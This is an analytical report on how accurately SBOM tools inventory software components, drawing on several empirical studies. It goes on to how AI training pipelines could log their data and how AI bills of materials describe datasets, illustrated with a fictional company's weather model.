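In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used six tools to generate SBOMs for 3,287 popular GitHub projects, mainly in C or C++, Java and Python. They ran the October 2024 versions of the tools and then the October 2025 versions, which gave them 55,444 SBOMs in total. They measured agreement between each pair of tools by dividing the number of packages that appeared on both tools' lists by the number on the longer list.

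Agreement in the first round averaged 7.84% for C and C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java. A year later it was slightly lower for all three.

Some of the low agreement between tools comes from how it was measured. If one tool lists 10 packages and another lists the same 10 plus 90 more, they score 10% without contradicting each other. One of the six tools, ScanCode, also matched almost nothing in the other lists, although leaving it out only raises the Java average to about 16%. The matching rule was fairly strict too, since a package's name had to match and its version and standard identifier had to be similar. Accepting the name alone raised agreement between Microsoft's tool and ORT from 2.7% to 76% for C and C++, because those two had mostly found the same packages but described them differently. For most other pairs, the change was much smaller.

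The tools' results also varied between versions. On average, a tool's 2025 list matched only about half of its 2024 list. A company that updates its SBOM tool could therefore see its inventory change substantially even though its product hasn't changed.

Wang and colleagues found two tools that used the same algorithm but reported different hashes for what looked like the same file. They blamed unclear rules for naming files and reproducing the hashes. Developers of a pipeline log would need to settle the same details, since a hash is only useful if everyone knows exactly which file it came from.

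### How many components they find

For 100 of the Python projects, Wang and colleagues made an answer key of 660 packages. They read the files where developers declare dependencies, searched the code for other libraries it uses, and looked up suppliers and licenses in official databases. Two of the researchers then checked every entry.

GitHub's tool had the best recall, at 58.5%, and a precision of 73.8%, but these figures cover only the 36 projects for which it produced a usable SBOM. The open-source tool cdxgen covered 98 projects and found 43% of the packages, but only 30% of its entries were correct. Three other tools had recall between 12% and 24%. ScanCode found none of the packages; half of its SBOMs listed only the project itself, and the rest listed only ScanCode.

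The precision figures probably understate the tools' precision. The reference list used for scoring averages fewer than seven packages per project and consists of fairly obvious dependencies, so if a tool found less obvious ones that the researchers hadn't listed, they could be counted as errors.

In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) used each language's own software to produce reference lists to check inventories against, covering 200 projects each in Python, Java and JavaScript. For Python, they installed each project's dependencies in an empty environment and listed what was installed. For Java, they had the build program Maven work out the full set of dependencies. For JavaScript, they used lockfiles, in which the program that downloads a project's libraries lists the exact version of everything it selected.

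The table shows the precision and recall of the four tools they tested:

| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 33.7% / 57.3% | 46.8% / 38.2% | 88.2% / 86.7% |
| Microsoft | 44.4% / 66.4% | 79.3% / 98.4% | 87.9% / 80.3% |
| Trivy | 20.3% / 32.3% | 55.7% / 54.9% | 65.1% / 26.5% |
| Syft | 13.2% / 34.1% | 55.7% / 36.9% | 63.8% / 40.0% |

In one study, Microsoft's tool found nearly all the components in Java projects but only two-thirds of those in Python projects. Wang and colleagues had measured its recall in Python at 24%. The two teams studied different projects, but much of the gap probably comes from the lists of correct components they checked the tool against. One team mostly listed components the code mentions, while the other listed those a computer ends up installing. An accuracy figure such as 66% therefore means little without the programming language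 and the type of list used.

The JavaScript results overstate the accuracy of GitHub's tool. Bhuiyan and colleagues included only JavaScript projects with lockfiles, which the tool reads, so they partly tested whether it could copy from the same files they used as the correct answers.

In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran Syft, Trivy and cdxgen on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects, first with fresh lockfiles and then without any. With lockfiles, cdxgen listed about 99% of the packages in each language. Syft listed 100% in Rust and 44% in JavaScript, and Trivy listed 84% in Rust and 33% in JavaScript. Without lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs and gave no warning. Missing lockfiles are common because many library developers don't publish them.

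### Licenses and suppliers

The tools were worse at describing components than at finding them. In the Python test by Wang and colleagues, no tool got the license right for more than 18.5% of the packages it had correctly identified. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that the best tool for licenses was right 27.6% of the time in Python, 60.2% in Java and 94.7% in JavaScript. Microsoft's tool found almost every Java component but gave the correct license for only 8.7% of those it found.

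A program doesn't need license information for its libraries to run, so the files that a tool reads often don't include it. The tool has to look up the license in an online database, and the result depends on the database. GitHub's tool found a license for 99% of JavaScript packages that had an exact version number, but for none of the 128,770 entries for packages in the Go language.

None of the 10,000 GitHub SBOMs that Bhuiyan and colleagues examined included the names of component suppliers, although the supplier's name was one of the seven fields in the 2021 minimum elements.

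### Inferring components and observing a build

Most SBOM tools infer what the finished program will contain from the file in which its developers declared its dependencies, without observing the build.

Suppose the WeatherDesk programmers wrote "FetchLib, version 2 or later" in that file. A tool can copy the line, but the line doesn't show whether the build used version 2.0 or 2.3, or that FetchLib depends on CryptoCore. A tool that observed the build would record each file as the build program opened or copied it, so it would list FetchLib 2.3 and CryptoCore 1.1 whether or not anyone had declared them.

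Inference goes wrong when the declaration is vague or incomplete. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked at 9,575 Python entries without versions in GitHub's SBOMs. In 62% of cases, the developers had declared the library without giving a version, and in the rest, the library wasn't in the declaration file the researchers checked. When a library has no version, GitHub's tool also leaves out the library's own dependencies. Wang and colleagues give simpler examples, such as developers who declared their dependencies in "install.txt" when the tools expected "requirements.txt".

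Some of the low scores come from disagreement about what belongs in an inventory, which the SBOM standards don't specify. Prado and colleagues traced the poor JavaScript results of Syft and Trivy to development dependencies, libraries that programmers use to write or test a program but don't ship with it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 libraries needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 development dependencies. It therefore listed only 31% of the libraries in the lockfile, but a customer who only cares about the finished product might consider the list complete.

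Prado and colleagues count the missing libraries against the tool because attackers have used development dependencies to get into software. Including these dependencies and leaving them out are both defensible, but Syft does neither consistently. It included them in projects that used a different program to manage their libraries. CISA asks for all components that "make up the target software", and it's unclear whether that covers development dependencies.

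Tools also miss whatever people add by hand. Container images package a program with everything it needs to run. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) examined popular images from the site Docker Hub to see which files the package records accounted for. On average, the records did not account for 30% of the files in an image, and no image was fully covered.

The researchers compared the files with package records, not with SBOMs, so the 30% is not an error rate for SBOM tools. Most of the unexplained files are also unlikely to matter. When the researchers kept only those that seemed able to affect how the program runs, about 1% of files remained. But they cite a study by Kawaguchi and colleagues that did test SBOM tools, on more than 3,500 images. About half of the images contained manually installed software, and well-known tools missed 30% to 70% of those installations.

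One container image that Reddypalle and colleagues examined held the popular program acme.sh. Its developers had copied everything in the current folder into the image, including a hidden file with a password-like token for their GitHub account. A later command deleted the file, but container images keep their earlier layers, so anyone who downloaded the image could still recover the token and use it to change the source code.

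### Whether recording during the build helps

If declarations are the problem, tools that run as part of the build should be more accurate. Early research on Java didn't settle whether they are. TechInformed describes a 2023 study in which researchers ran six tools on 26 Java projects and found that the tools could produce different lists for the same project. That disagreement doesn't show which kind of tool is more accurate.

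The best newer evidence comes from projects without lockfiles. For JavaScript projects, cdxgen tried to install the dependencies itself. When the installation worked, its list closely matched the one Prado and colleagues had made by installing the same project. For Rust projects, it only read the declaration file and found 3.2% of the packages. This figure understates the tool's accuracy, because an entry with a version range instead of an exact version counted as a miss. The comparison is still better than most because, although the languages differ, the tool was the same and the lockfile was missing in both cases.

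However, even a tool that runs during the build can only be inferring what the software contains. Reddypalle and colleagues examined plugins for Jenkins, a program that companies use to automate their builds. Some developers had put library files in a plugin's folder without declaring them in Maven. SBOM tools that run during the build take their list from Maven, so they left those files out. Another 57 plugins contained a different version of a library from the one their developers had declared. In such cases the SBOM could list a safe version while the plugin contained a vulnerable one.

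To avoid this, Reddypalle and colleagues want SBOMs to draw on records of what each build step actually did. They mention a project called SBOMit that works this way, but give no figures for its accuracy. None of the four teams used the same projects to compare a tool that observes the build with one that reads declarations, so their results don't show how large the advantage is.

A build record also doesn't cover later changes. Reddypalle and colleagues checked servers at a company with about 9,000 engineers that kept the SBOMs from its builds. After the builds, setup scripts had downloaded other programs onto the servers, some from websites that no longer existed.

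### What a recipient can rely on

CISA's statement that recipients can now expect accurate SBOM data is reasonable for a Rust project with a lockfile. It is too optimistic for Python, and it is wrong for licenses in most of the cases researchers have measured.

In CISA's defense, the researchers ran the tools as outsiders, on open-source projects. A company that makes an SBOM for its own product can give the tool better information and correct the result. The tools also change quickly. Prado and colleagues note that slightly older versions of Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs for one common type of JavaScript lockfile, while the versions they tested produced partial ones.

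CISA says organizations may consider errors when they assess risk, including errors caused by a supplier's choice of an inadequate tool. But its minimum elements don't include accuracy checks, so a buyer would have to find those errors without much help. An SBOM that lists 44% of the components is harder to recognize as incomplete than an empty one, because it looks much like a full list.

Supporters of SBOMs can fairly reply that an imperfect inventory is still useful. If the inventory had a recall of 60%, the hospital would find six of WeatherDesk's ten components without asking anyone. Bhuiyan and colleagues tried this on a large scale by looking up the listed components in a public database of security flaws. Looking up the components in GitHub's SBOMs, which tended to be the longest, turned up the most known flaws in almost every language.

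Some of those matches were probably false alarms, because whether a flaw applies can depend on the software's version. When the researchers looked up version 77.0.3 of the Python library setuptools, the database returned two flaws. Without the version number, it returned six, and a user would have had to work out which applied.

The reply works for components that are on the list. If the hospital finds CryptoCore 1.1 in an SBOM, it has good reason to investigate, even if the rest of the list is poor. But it can't be reassured by CryptoCore's absence unless recall is close to 100%.

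### Whether people would do better

An imperfect pipeline log is still worth having if it is better than what a developer's staff would write, so it would help to know how SBOM tools compare with software inventories written by hand.

None of the four teams tested this. The closest thing is Wang and colleagues' list of 660 packages, which researchers checked entry by entry. But they were making an answer key, and a programmer filling in a form before a product launch would probably take less care. Wang and colleagues also considered using the SBOMs that some projects had already published, but decided against it because tools had generated most of them.

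The indirect evidence doesn't suggest that people would do better than the tools. Many of the tools' errors start in declaration files, which developers often write by hand. About 74% of the 660 packages had no declared version, and the researchers had to search the code for libraries that nobody had declared. Modern software also probably has too many dependencies for anyone to keep a list up to date by hand. The average JavaScript project in the study by Bhuiyan and colleagues had 1,143 dependencies, and about 1,024 of them were dependencies of dependencies, which the project's own programmers may never have heard of.

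### The lesson for training data

Machine-generated software inventories are accurate only under certain conditions, which the lockfile illustrates. A program writes the lockfile as it selects the libraries, and researchers trusted the result enough to use it as an answer key. The tools that did badly were also automatic, but they worked from descriptions that people had written earlier for another purpose.

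A developer of AI models could build either kind of record. If the program that loads the training data logged each file as it opened it, the record would resemble a lockfile. If a separate tool compiled an inventory afterward from configuration files and the web pages that describe public datasets, it would repeat any mistakes in those sources, including [errors in the stated licenses]. The second record would still be machine-generated, so a regulator who asked only for a "machine-generated" record would have to accept it.

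## What a training pipeline does and what its log can record

A software build and a training run both pass files through a series of programs, each of which could log what it did. But a build uses almost everything programmers give it, while a training pipeline throws away most of its input, repeats some of the rest, and blends what it keeps into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The hospital can run a tool on its finished copy of WeatherDesk and find at least some of the libraries inside. Nobody can list all the documents a model learned from by inspecting the finished model, so a full list has to come from the pipeline.

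### From web page to finished model

Pipelines vary, but most developers of language models go through roughly these stages:

| Stage | What the programs do | What they can log |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Download pages, copy in purchased datasets | Web address or seller, time, hash of each file |
| Text extraction | Strip menus and code from pages, turn scans into text | Failures, hash of the extracted text |
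| Filtering | Drop spam, unwanted languages and low-scoring text | Each rule and threshold, and which rule dropped which document |
| Removal of duplicates | Drop copies and near-copies | Which copy survived |
| Mixing | Set how much of each source to use | Share of each source, number of repeats |
| Tokenization | Turn text into tokens | Tokens per document |
| Feeding batches | Shuffle the tokens and send them to the model in groups | Order of the batches, last batch reached |
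| Post-training | Train the model further on example answers and on graded answers of its own | Prompts, answers, grades, and which models wrote or graded them |

At each stage, the programs can also log their version, their settings, and how many documents went in and came out. When they make random choices, they can log the random seed, a starting number that reproduces the same choices in a later run. These entries don't include the staff's reasons for choosing a filter.

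Removing duplicates can hide a source. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its data and code. According to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the pipeline groups near-identical web pages and keeps the one with the latest crawl date. If 50 websites carried the same short story, the pipeline would keep only one address, which might not be the author's. If she then searched the log for her own website, she would find nothing, even though the model had trained on her story. To prevent this, a developer would have to log each dropped page along with the page kept in its place.

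The order of the batches also affects the result. In the title of a paper on fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset), Sweeney (2026) calls batch order a "first-order source" of noise.

Post-training has no real equivalent in a software build. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model grades them, and the pipeline adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. The model therefore learns from text that didn't exist when the run began, so no list made in advance could include it. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) found from Olmo 3's training scripts that Qwen3-32B, a model from another developer, graded answers to prompts that had no checkable solution. A complete log would include those grades.

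### Acquired, read, kept and trained on

People use "training data" to mean four different things. The data a company has acquired is everything it holds a copy of. The data its pipeline has read is everything a program in the pipeline opened, including what the program then rejected. The data it has kept is what remains after filtering and removing duplicates. The data it has trained on is what the model learned from. A record of this data needs to list the documents and how many times the pipeline used each one in training, because it may use some several times and others never.

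Models that share a dataset can go through it a different number of times during training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how Ai2 trained four sizes of its earlier OLMo 2 model on the same mix. The two smallest went through it once, the next about 1.2 times and the largest about 1.5 times. A manifest lists the exact files or documents in a dataset, usually with a hash for each, so it would be identical for all four models.

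A company also trains many models that it never releases. While preparing Olmo 3, its developers considered 25 sources of math data, tested them in 80 short training runs, and settled on a combination of five. A complete log would show data from the rejected sources entering a model, but not the released one. Each log entry therefore has to identify its training run, and someone has to record which runs led to the released model.

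### A million pages and one purchased dataset

Suppose WeatherDesk Inc., the fictional software company, trains a small model to answer questions about the weather. It crawls a million web pages and buys 20,000 articles from a magazine publisher. Its log contains these counts:

| | Web pages | Magazine articles |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Read | 980,000 | 20,000 |
| Left after text extraction | 950,000 | 20,000 |
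| Left after filtering | 250,000 | 19,000 |
| Left after removal of duplicates | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| Tokens kept | 80 million | 30 million |
| Copies of each document in the mix | 1 | 4 |
| Tokens in the mix | 80 million | 120 million |
| Tokens trained on | 60 million | 90 million |

The pipeline never read 20,000 of the web pages because an employee mistyped a folder name. Another 30,000 contained no usable text. The filters dropped 700,000 pages and 1,000 articles, and the next program removed 150,000 duplicate pages and 4,000 duplicate articles. The company used each remaining article four times because the writing was good, which produced a mix of 200 million tokens. It shuffled the mix and stopped training after 150 million tokens, when the model was no longer improving. On average, the model trained on each magazine article three times and each web page 0.75 times. In post-training,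 the company also trained the model on 3 million tokens of questions and answers that another company's model had written.

An employee can find each source's share by adding up the tokens in the batches that reached the model. Excluding post-training, the web supplied 60 million of the 150 million tokens, or 40%, and the magazine supplied the other 60%.

Suppose the employee writes the disclosure from the acquisition list. It contains 1,020,000 documents, 98% of them web pages, so he could honestly write that the model learned from the web with a small licensed supplement. If he counted the tokens the company kept, the web's share would be 73%. A reader couldn't learn from either figure that most of the training came from one magazine.

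The top domains change as well:

| Website | Pages acquired | Pages kept | Tokens trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion forum | 300,000 | 12,000 | 3 million |
| National weather service | 60,000 | 20,000 | 15 million |
| Encyclopedia | 40,000 | 30,000 | 24 million |
| The magazine's own website | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6 million |
| All others | 590,000 | 34,000 | 12 million |

The forum has the most pages in the crawl, but most of its posts were short or repetitive, and it comes last of the four named sites by tokens trained on. The EU form ranks domains by amount of content, but as Bertuzzi pointed out, developers couldn't tell how to measure that amount. WeatherDesk could use a log to rank the sites by pages or by tokens, but the regulator would still have to choose which ranking to use.

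Even the 60% figure depends on a choice inside the pipeline. The 4,000 articles that the program removed as duplicates were also on the magazine's website, and the program kept the web copies. The log counts their 6 million tokens as web data. If the company credited those tokens to the magazine, the magazine's share would be 64%.

### What existing tools record

Developers already have software for keeping such records, most of it designed to help them repeat experiments and find mistakes. Its makers often call these records "lineage". *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "lineage" for how data changes over time and "provenance" for where it came from, though people often treat the two words as synonyms.

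The World Wide Web Consortium's 2013 PROV standard provides a common vocabulary. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, PROV has entities, activities and agents, with relations such as "used" and "wasGeneratedBy". In the WeatherDesk example, the filtered pages are an entity, the filtering job is an activity that used the extracted pages, and the company is an agent. PROV defines how to write this down, but a separate program has to record it.

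OpenLineage is a format for the messages that data-processing jobs send as they run. According to OpenLineage's *Facets & Extensibility*, a message generally gives the event's type, creator and time. Optional blocks called facets add details about the job, the run, and the inputs and outputs. The example in OpenLineage's *Dataset Facets* identifies a dataset by a database address and a table name. Both stay the same when the table's contents change, so a developer who wants to show exactly what a job read has to add a version or a hash.

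MLflow, a widely used program for tracking training experiments, does compute a hash. According to its documentation, it records a name, the hash and a source for each dataset, and optionally statistics and a description of the columns. If the programmer doesn't choose a name, MLflow uses "dataset". Databricks, a data company, warns in *Log Inputs* that the source may not reproduce the dataset exactly if somebody changed the data before using it with MLflow. WeatherDesk's record could therefore point to the folder with a million crawled pages, although the company trained only on the pages left after filtering.

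Automatic tracking isn't always on, either. Databricks starts it when a user attaches a notebook to an ordinary cluster of its computers, but the programmer has to switch it on when using its "serverless" machines.

DVC, a tool for tracking versions of large files, produces the record closest to the lockfiles that made some SBOM tools accurate. In DVC's *Defining Pipelines*, a programmer describes each stage as a command with the files it needs and the files it produces. DVC writes a lockfile after running the command, and a guide on Mintlify shows an entry with an input file's path, hash and size. But the programmer chooses which files to declare, and DVC's documentation says only that code should "ideally" read and write just those files. If a script also opens an undeclared file, the lockfile won't include it, so the list of files can be incomplete even when the hashes are exact.

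*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that DVC and MLflow together give "full lineage", which overstates what they record. In *yProv4ML*, Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) write that tools such as MLflow do little to track lineage and store what they collect in proprietary formats. They built a program that writes PROV records instead.

Marin, a project that develops language models in public, has made record-keeping harder to skip. Marin's *Executor framework* describes how each step in its pipeline saves its output in a folder whose name includes a hash of the step's settings and of all the earlier steps it depends on. If someone changes a filter's threshold, the folder for the filtered data gets a new name, and so do the folders for everything made from it. The hash covers only settings that programmers have marked as versioned, so they can still leave a setting out.

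### What Olmo 3's developers recorded

Olmo 3 is among the best-documented pipelines of its size. Its developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They filtered these down to 38.8 billion, then removed exact copies, which left 12.8 billion. Two more rounds removed near-copies and repeated passages, leaving 9.7 billion documents with 36.5 terabytes of text. The developers sorted these into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, and the folder names on Ai2's download page still include both.

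The report also gives separate figures for the data kept and the mix that the developers prepared for the first and longest stage of training. The shares of the data kept follow from its totals:

| Source | Tokens kept | Tokens in the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion (87.4%) | 4.51 trillion (76.1%) |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion (10.4%) | 805 billion (13.6%) |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion (1.5%) | 409 billion (6.9%) |
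| Math web pages | 34.1 billion (0.4%) | 152 billion (2.6%) |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion (0.2%) | 50.8 billion (0.9%) |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion (0.04%) | 2.51 billion (0.04%) |

The developers trained on the code about three times and on the math pages more than four times. They left out the lowest-quality web pages and repeated the highest-quality ones up to seven times. A summary based on the data they kept would show math pages at about a seventh of their real share.

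Not every model trained on the whole mix. The model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) went through all 5.93 trillion tokens, but the developers stopped the 32-billion-parameter model at 5.5 trillion, so it wasn't trained on about 7% of the mix in that stage.

In a footnote, the developers describe the mixes they released as "reconstructions" of the data they sampled during training, and say that the documents included are unique. But the table in the report lists 526 million GitHub documents in the mix and only 167 million in the data kept, so it almost certainly counts a repeated document each time it appears. A log with separate fields for document numbers and repeat counts would have avoided this small slip in an unusually open report.

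Open data also doesn't guarantee that outsiders study the right version. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) estimated how often certain phrases appeared in OLMo 2's training data. It searched Dolma 1.7, an earlier Ai2 dataset, instead of the actual mix, and warned that its rates were approximate.

Other open developers publish similar material. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces the release of weights, settings, data mixtures and code for every major stage of a newer model. Settings and code show what a pipeline should do, which may differ from what it did. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) explicitly makes this distinction for a model with 120 billion parameters. The model's developers published the code but describe the saved logs as internal evidence of how they produced the model "at a level finer than the code can express".

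Marin's developers also wrote accounts of their training runs from memory and records. In the account for their 8-billion-parameter model, they warn that they wrote it after the run and that it "may contain minor inaccuracies".

### What the log would cost to store

A log entry with a document's web address, a hash, a time and a code for any filter that dropped it might take 150 bytes. Entries for the 9.7 billion web documents that Olmo 3's developers kept would take about 1.5 terabytes, or 4% of the size of those documents' text. Logging every dropped document too would bring the total to about 38 terabytes, slightly more than the kept text.

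A 38-terabyte log is affordable to store. At $20 per terabyte per month, it would cost $760 a month, whereas the developers estimated the computing cost of training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million. Storing the rejected pages, so that somebody could rerun the filters, would cost much more, as would keeping a more detailed log. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) reports that tracking every value in a table takes a lot of memory and slows recording.

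### A training run that others can repeat

Some software projects have reproducible builds, in which anyone who starts with the same source code gets an identical program. Training doesn't normally give identical results, even with the same data in the same order. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition changes the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. Over thousands of steps, these small differences lead to different weights.

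In *OPEN-1B* (2026), Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed these differences by forcing every chip to do the arithmetic in one fixed order, and trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model this way. Anyone can rerun a single training step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches the published hash.

For a pipeline log, the most useful part of their work is how they fixed the order of the data. The training seed (42) and the manifests determine which source supplies the next document and which document it is, regardless of the number of machines. To resume after a stop, the program needs only a small record that includes the number of documents taken from each source, the state of the random number generator and any leftover tokens. A developer who works this way can recreate all 80,957 batches from the seed, the manifests and the code, and doesn't have to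 store a list of them.

Donaghy and colleagues made training reproducible, but this took about five times as much computing as standard software would have. The standard version they used for comparison received its data in the same fixed order, so the extra computing came from the arithmetic and not from keeping track of the data. Large developers could probably adopt the record of the data without the arithmetic.

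The run also shows why "trained on" needs a careful definition. The model processed 400 billion of the 450 billion tokens available, or 0.89 of a full pass. On ten steps, the program skipped the weight update because an adjustment had been suspiciously large. Those steps contained about 47 million tokens, which a log of batches would count as training data even though the model learned nothing from them. That is about 0.01% of the total, but the difference might matter to a novelist whose book was in one of those batches.

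### Where the log breaks

The simplest gap appears when someone copies data into storage without using the pipeline. Suppose a WeatherDesk engineer downloads a collection of books at home, brings it in on a disk and saves it in the folder of purchased articles. The log would list the files and their hashes from the moment the pipeline opened them, but it would give the wrong source. Tools that track only data passing through their own commands can fail to record even that a file was opened. Anyscale, which sells a service for running AI programs on many machines, captures lineage for datasets that programmers read or write through one set of commands. A developer could close this second gap by having the training program reject any file without a log entry, though the entry could still name the wrong source.

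Pipelines also lose information about documents. In TensorFlow's catalog, each document in the first version of Ai2's Dolma dataset (3.4 billion documents, 9.61 tebibytes) has an ID, a source, two dates and its text, but no separate field for a web address or a hash. Later, the pipeline joins documents end to end and cuts them into pieces of equal length. In OPEN-1B, each piece is 4,097 tokens long and may contain parts of several documents. Unless the program keeps an index of where each document starts, someone looking at a batch sees only a row of numbers.

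Interruptions cause a different kind of error. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B in seven segments because of engineering problems, restarting each time from an earlier saved copy, or checkpoint. The restarts repeated some steps, and they used the overlap to check that the results matched. A log that added up every batch would count the repeated ones twice.

Marin's largest model was harder to train. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that the team moved the run to older chips partway through and then saw sudden jumps in the model's error rate. Several fixes failed to stop them. Marin's own account lists about 2,000 steps of attempted recoveries and diagnostic restarts, covering roughly 20 billion tokens. Some of that data probably went into versions of the model that the team abandoned. To work out which data the final model was trained on, a reader of the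 log would have to trace that model's checkpoints backward and ignore the other branches.

Merging models makes it ambiguous how many times the final model was trained on a document. For a later stage of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, the developers trained two copies in parallel on 100 billion tokens each and then combined their weights. If both copies used the same documents, each document could be counted once or twice, and neither count is quite right. A log can record both runs and the merge, which is more accurate than a single number.

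Developers can solve most of these problems by recording more inside their own pipelines. Datasets assembled by others are harder to document, because the developer wasn't there when they were made. OPEN-1B is precise but has this gap. Its developers took four public datasets and relied mainly on the creators' filtering. They also didn't remove the overlap between two of the web datasets. They state that the model saw no document twice, but by "document" they mean a dataset entry, so the model could have seen a page twice if it appears in both datasets.

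Provenance software often records little about datasets it did not produce. *Gypscie* (2026) describes a system for managing AI data and models. The system logs the operation and inputs behind every dataset it produces, but for a dataset from elsewhere, it stores a description of the source.

Late in the 32B run, Marin's team discovered contamination from GSM8K, a set of school math problems that developers use to test models. It had come from a stored copy of Dolmino, a ready-made collection that Ai2 assembled for OLMo 2. A pipeline that takes in such a collection would log its name and perhaps its hash, neither of which would show that it contains GSM8K problems. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that the file listing one Dolmino mix does name GSM8K's training problems, but that information hadn't been passed along with the data.

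Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to trace such ingredients for four openly documented models, including Olmo 3. They started by hand but gave up when many hours of work on a single model did not produce a reasonably complete list. They then built a system based on Claude Code, an AI programming agent, that reads papers, web pages and code and traces each dataset back to its sources. It found 1,060 dependencies that a second AI check verified.

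Code often filled in what the papers left out, but it has limits too. The main text of the paper on a model called DR Tulu says that OpenAI's models generated the model's training data. A reference in the appendix led the researchers to another tool, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. Users can change that default, but a log of the run would show which model wrote the data. In another case, part of a published Nvidia dataset consisted of placeholders, and users had to run a script to fetch the missing material. A hash of the published dataset wouldn't match a hash of the completed version that a model could train on.

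A developer can also inherit data through a model. If WeatherDesk had started from weights downloaded from another company, its log would contain a hash of the weights but nothing about the documents used to train them. This happens less often than inheritance through data. Adhikesaven and colleagues made a wider count that included what their system learned about earlier models and datasets. They found 28 links in which developers built one model directly from another's weights, and 350 in which a model or dataset helped to generate, filter or otherwise change training data.

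Data that reaches a developer through other collections is like a transitive dependency in software, which a supplier can list if the makers of each library have listed theirs. A developer could attach its data suppliers' logs to its own. But many older datasets that developers still use have no logs. Olmo 3's collection of research papers in LaTeX stops at April 2023 and reached Ai2 through two other collections, so a log that began when Ai2 downloaded the papers would start at the third step.

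## How bills of materials describe datasets

A log with billions of entries is too long for most readers, so a developer who wanted to disclose its contents would have to condense it. An AI bill of materials, which extends the SBOM to list models and datasets as well as software, already provides a format for this, with one entry per dataset. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends that the entry link to the dataset with a reference and a hash, because including the raw data is often impractical or undesirable. If the hash is of a manifest, the entry also identifies the exact list of documents.

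### The ten dataset elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". The list has 50 elements in seven groups, and ten of the elements describe datasets. All 50 are voluntary and supplement the ordinary SBOM elements.

The table shows which of the ten a developer could fill in from a thorough pipeline log:

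| Element | What it covers | From a log? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The name its creator gave it | In part | The pipeline may only have a folder name |
| Description | Its main intended use, such as pre-training or evaluation | In part | The log shows which stage used the data, but not what staff intended |
| Content | Subject, structure and file format | In part | Programs detect formats reliably and subjects less so |
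| Identifier | A web address or similar reference | Yes | The pipeline can log the address or assign its own reference |
| Hash | A hash of the dataset | Yes | A program computes it |
| Provenance | Origin, creator, collection method and processing | In part | The log covers only steps inside the developer's own pipeline |
| Statistical properties | Figures such as averages and ranges | Yes | A program computes them once somebody has chosen which ones |
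| Sensitivity | Whether it includes personal, copyrighted, medical or national security data | Human judgment | Software can flag an email address, but copyright and security status are partly legal questions |
| Dependency relationship | Software used to make it, and any dataset it largely derives from | In part | The log lacks whatever happened before the data arrived |
| License | The terms of use | Human judgment | A program can copy a label, but somebody has to decide whether it applies |

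The elements marked "in part" would take little work to complete. WeatherDesk's log would show when its 20,000 magazine articles arrived and how many the filters dropped. An employee would have to add that the company bought the articles from the publisher, but only once for the whole dataset. The two elements that depend on judgment are harder to complete, and a novelist or a privacy regulator would probably look at them first.

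The ten elements leave out how much of each dataset the model trained on, and how many times. The magazine supplied 60% of the tokens in WeatherDesk's main training run, but the company could complete every element without revealing that. WeatherDesk could add the figure under statistical properties, although the G7's examples of these are measures such as the mean and variance.

The G7 agencies also don't define how much data one entry may cover. WeatherDesk could treat its million web pages as a single dataset called "web crawl", fill in all ten elements, and name no websites. The EU form requires developers to list at least the top domains, so a full bill of materials could be less informative than a written disclosure. Ordinary SBOMs have less of this problem because CISA expects authors to list every component, however deeply nested.

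### One entry in three formats

SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main SBOM formats, have fields for datasets. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a format for describing a dataset so that programs can find and load it. A Croissant file accompanies the dataset, and a developer could copy information from a supplier's file into the bill of materials that accompanies the model or product that used the dataset.

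Here is a shortened entry for WeatherDesk's magazine articles, with the field that would hold each item:

| WeatherDesk's entry | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX | Croissant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name: Magazine articles | name | name | name |
| Version: 2026-03-03 | packageVersion | version | version |
| Hash: 5d20b8… | verifiedUsing | hashes | sha256 |
| Collection: bought from the publisher | dataCollectionProcess | description | dataCollection |
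| Sensitive personal data: unknown | hasSensitivePersonalInformation | sensitiveData | personalSensitiveInformation |
| License: publisher's agreement | hasDeclaredLicense | licenses | license |

SPDX has had a set of fields for datasets, called the Dataset profile, since version 3.0 came out in April 2024. According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the profile covers a dataset's origins, size, preprocessing and intended use, the methods used to anonymize personal data, and risks such as bias. SPDX put a release candidate of version 3.1 out for review in January 2026, and *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists the Dataset profile among the updated parts.

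CycloneDX lets an author list a dataset as a separate component and link to it from the model's entry, which can also include training settings and ethical considerations.

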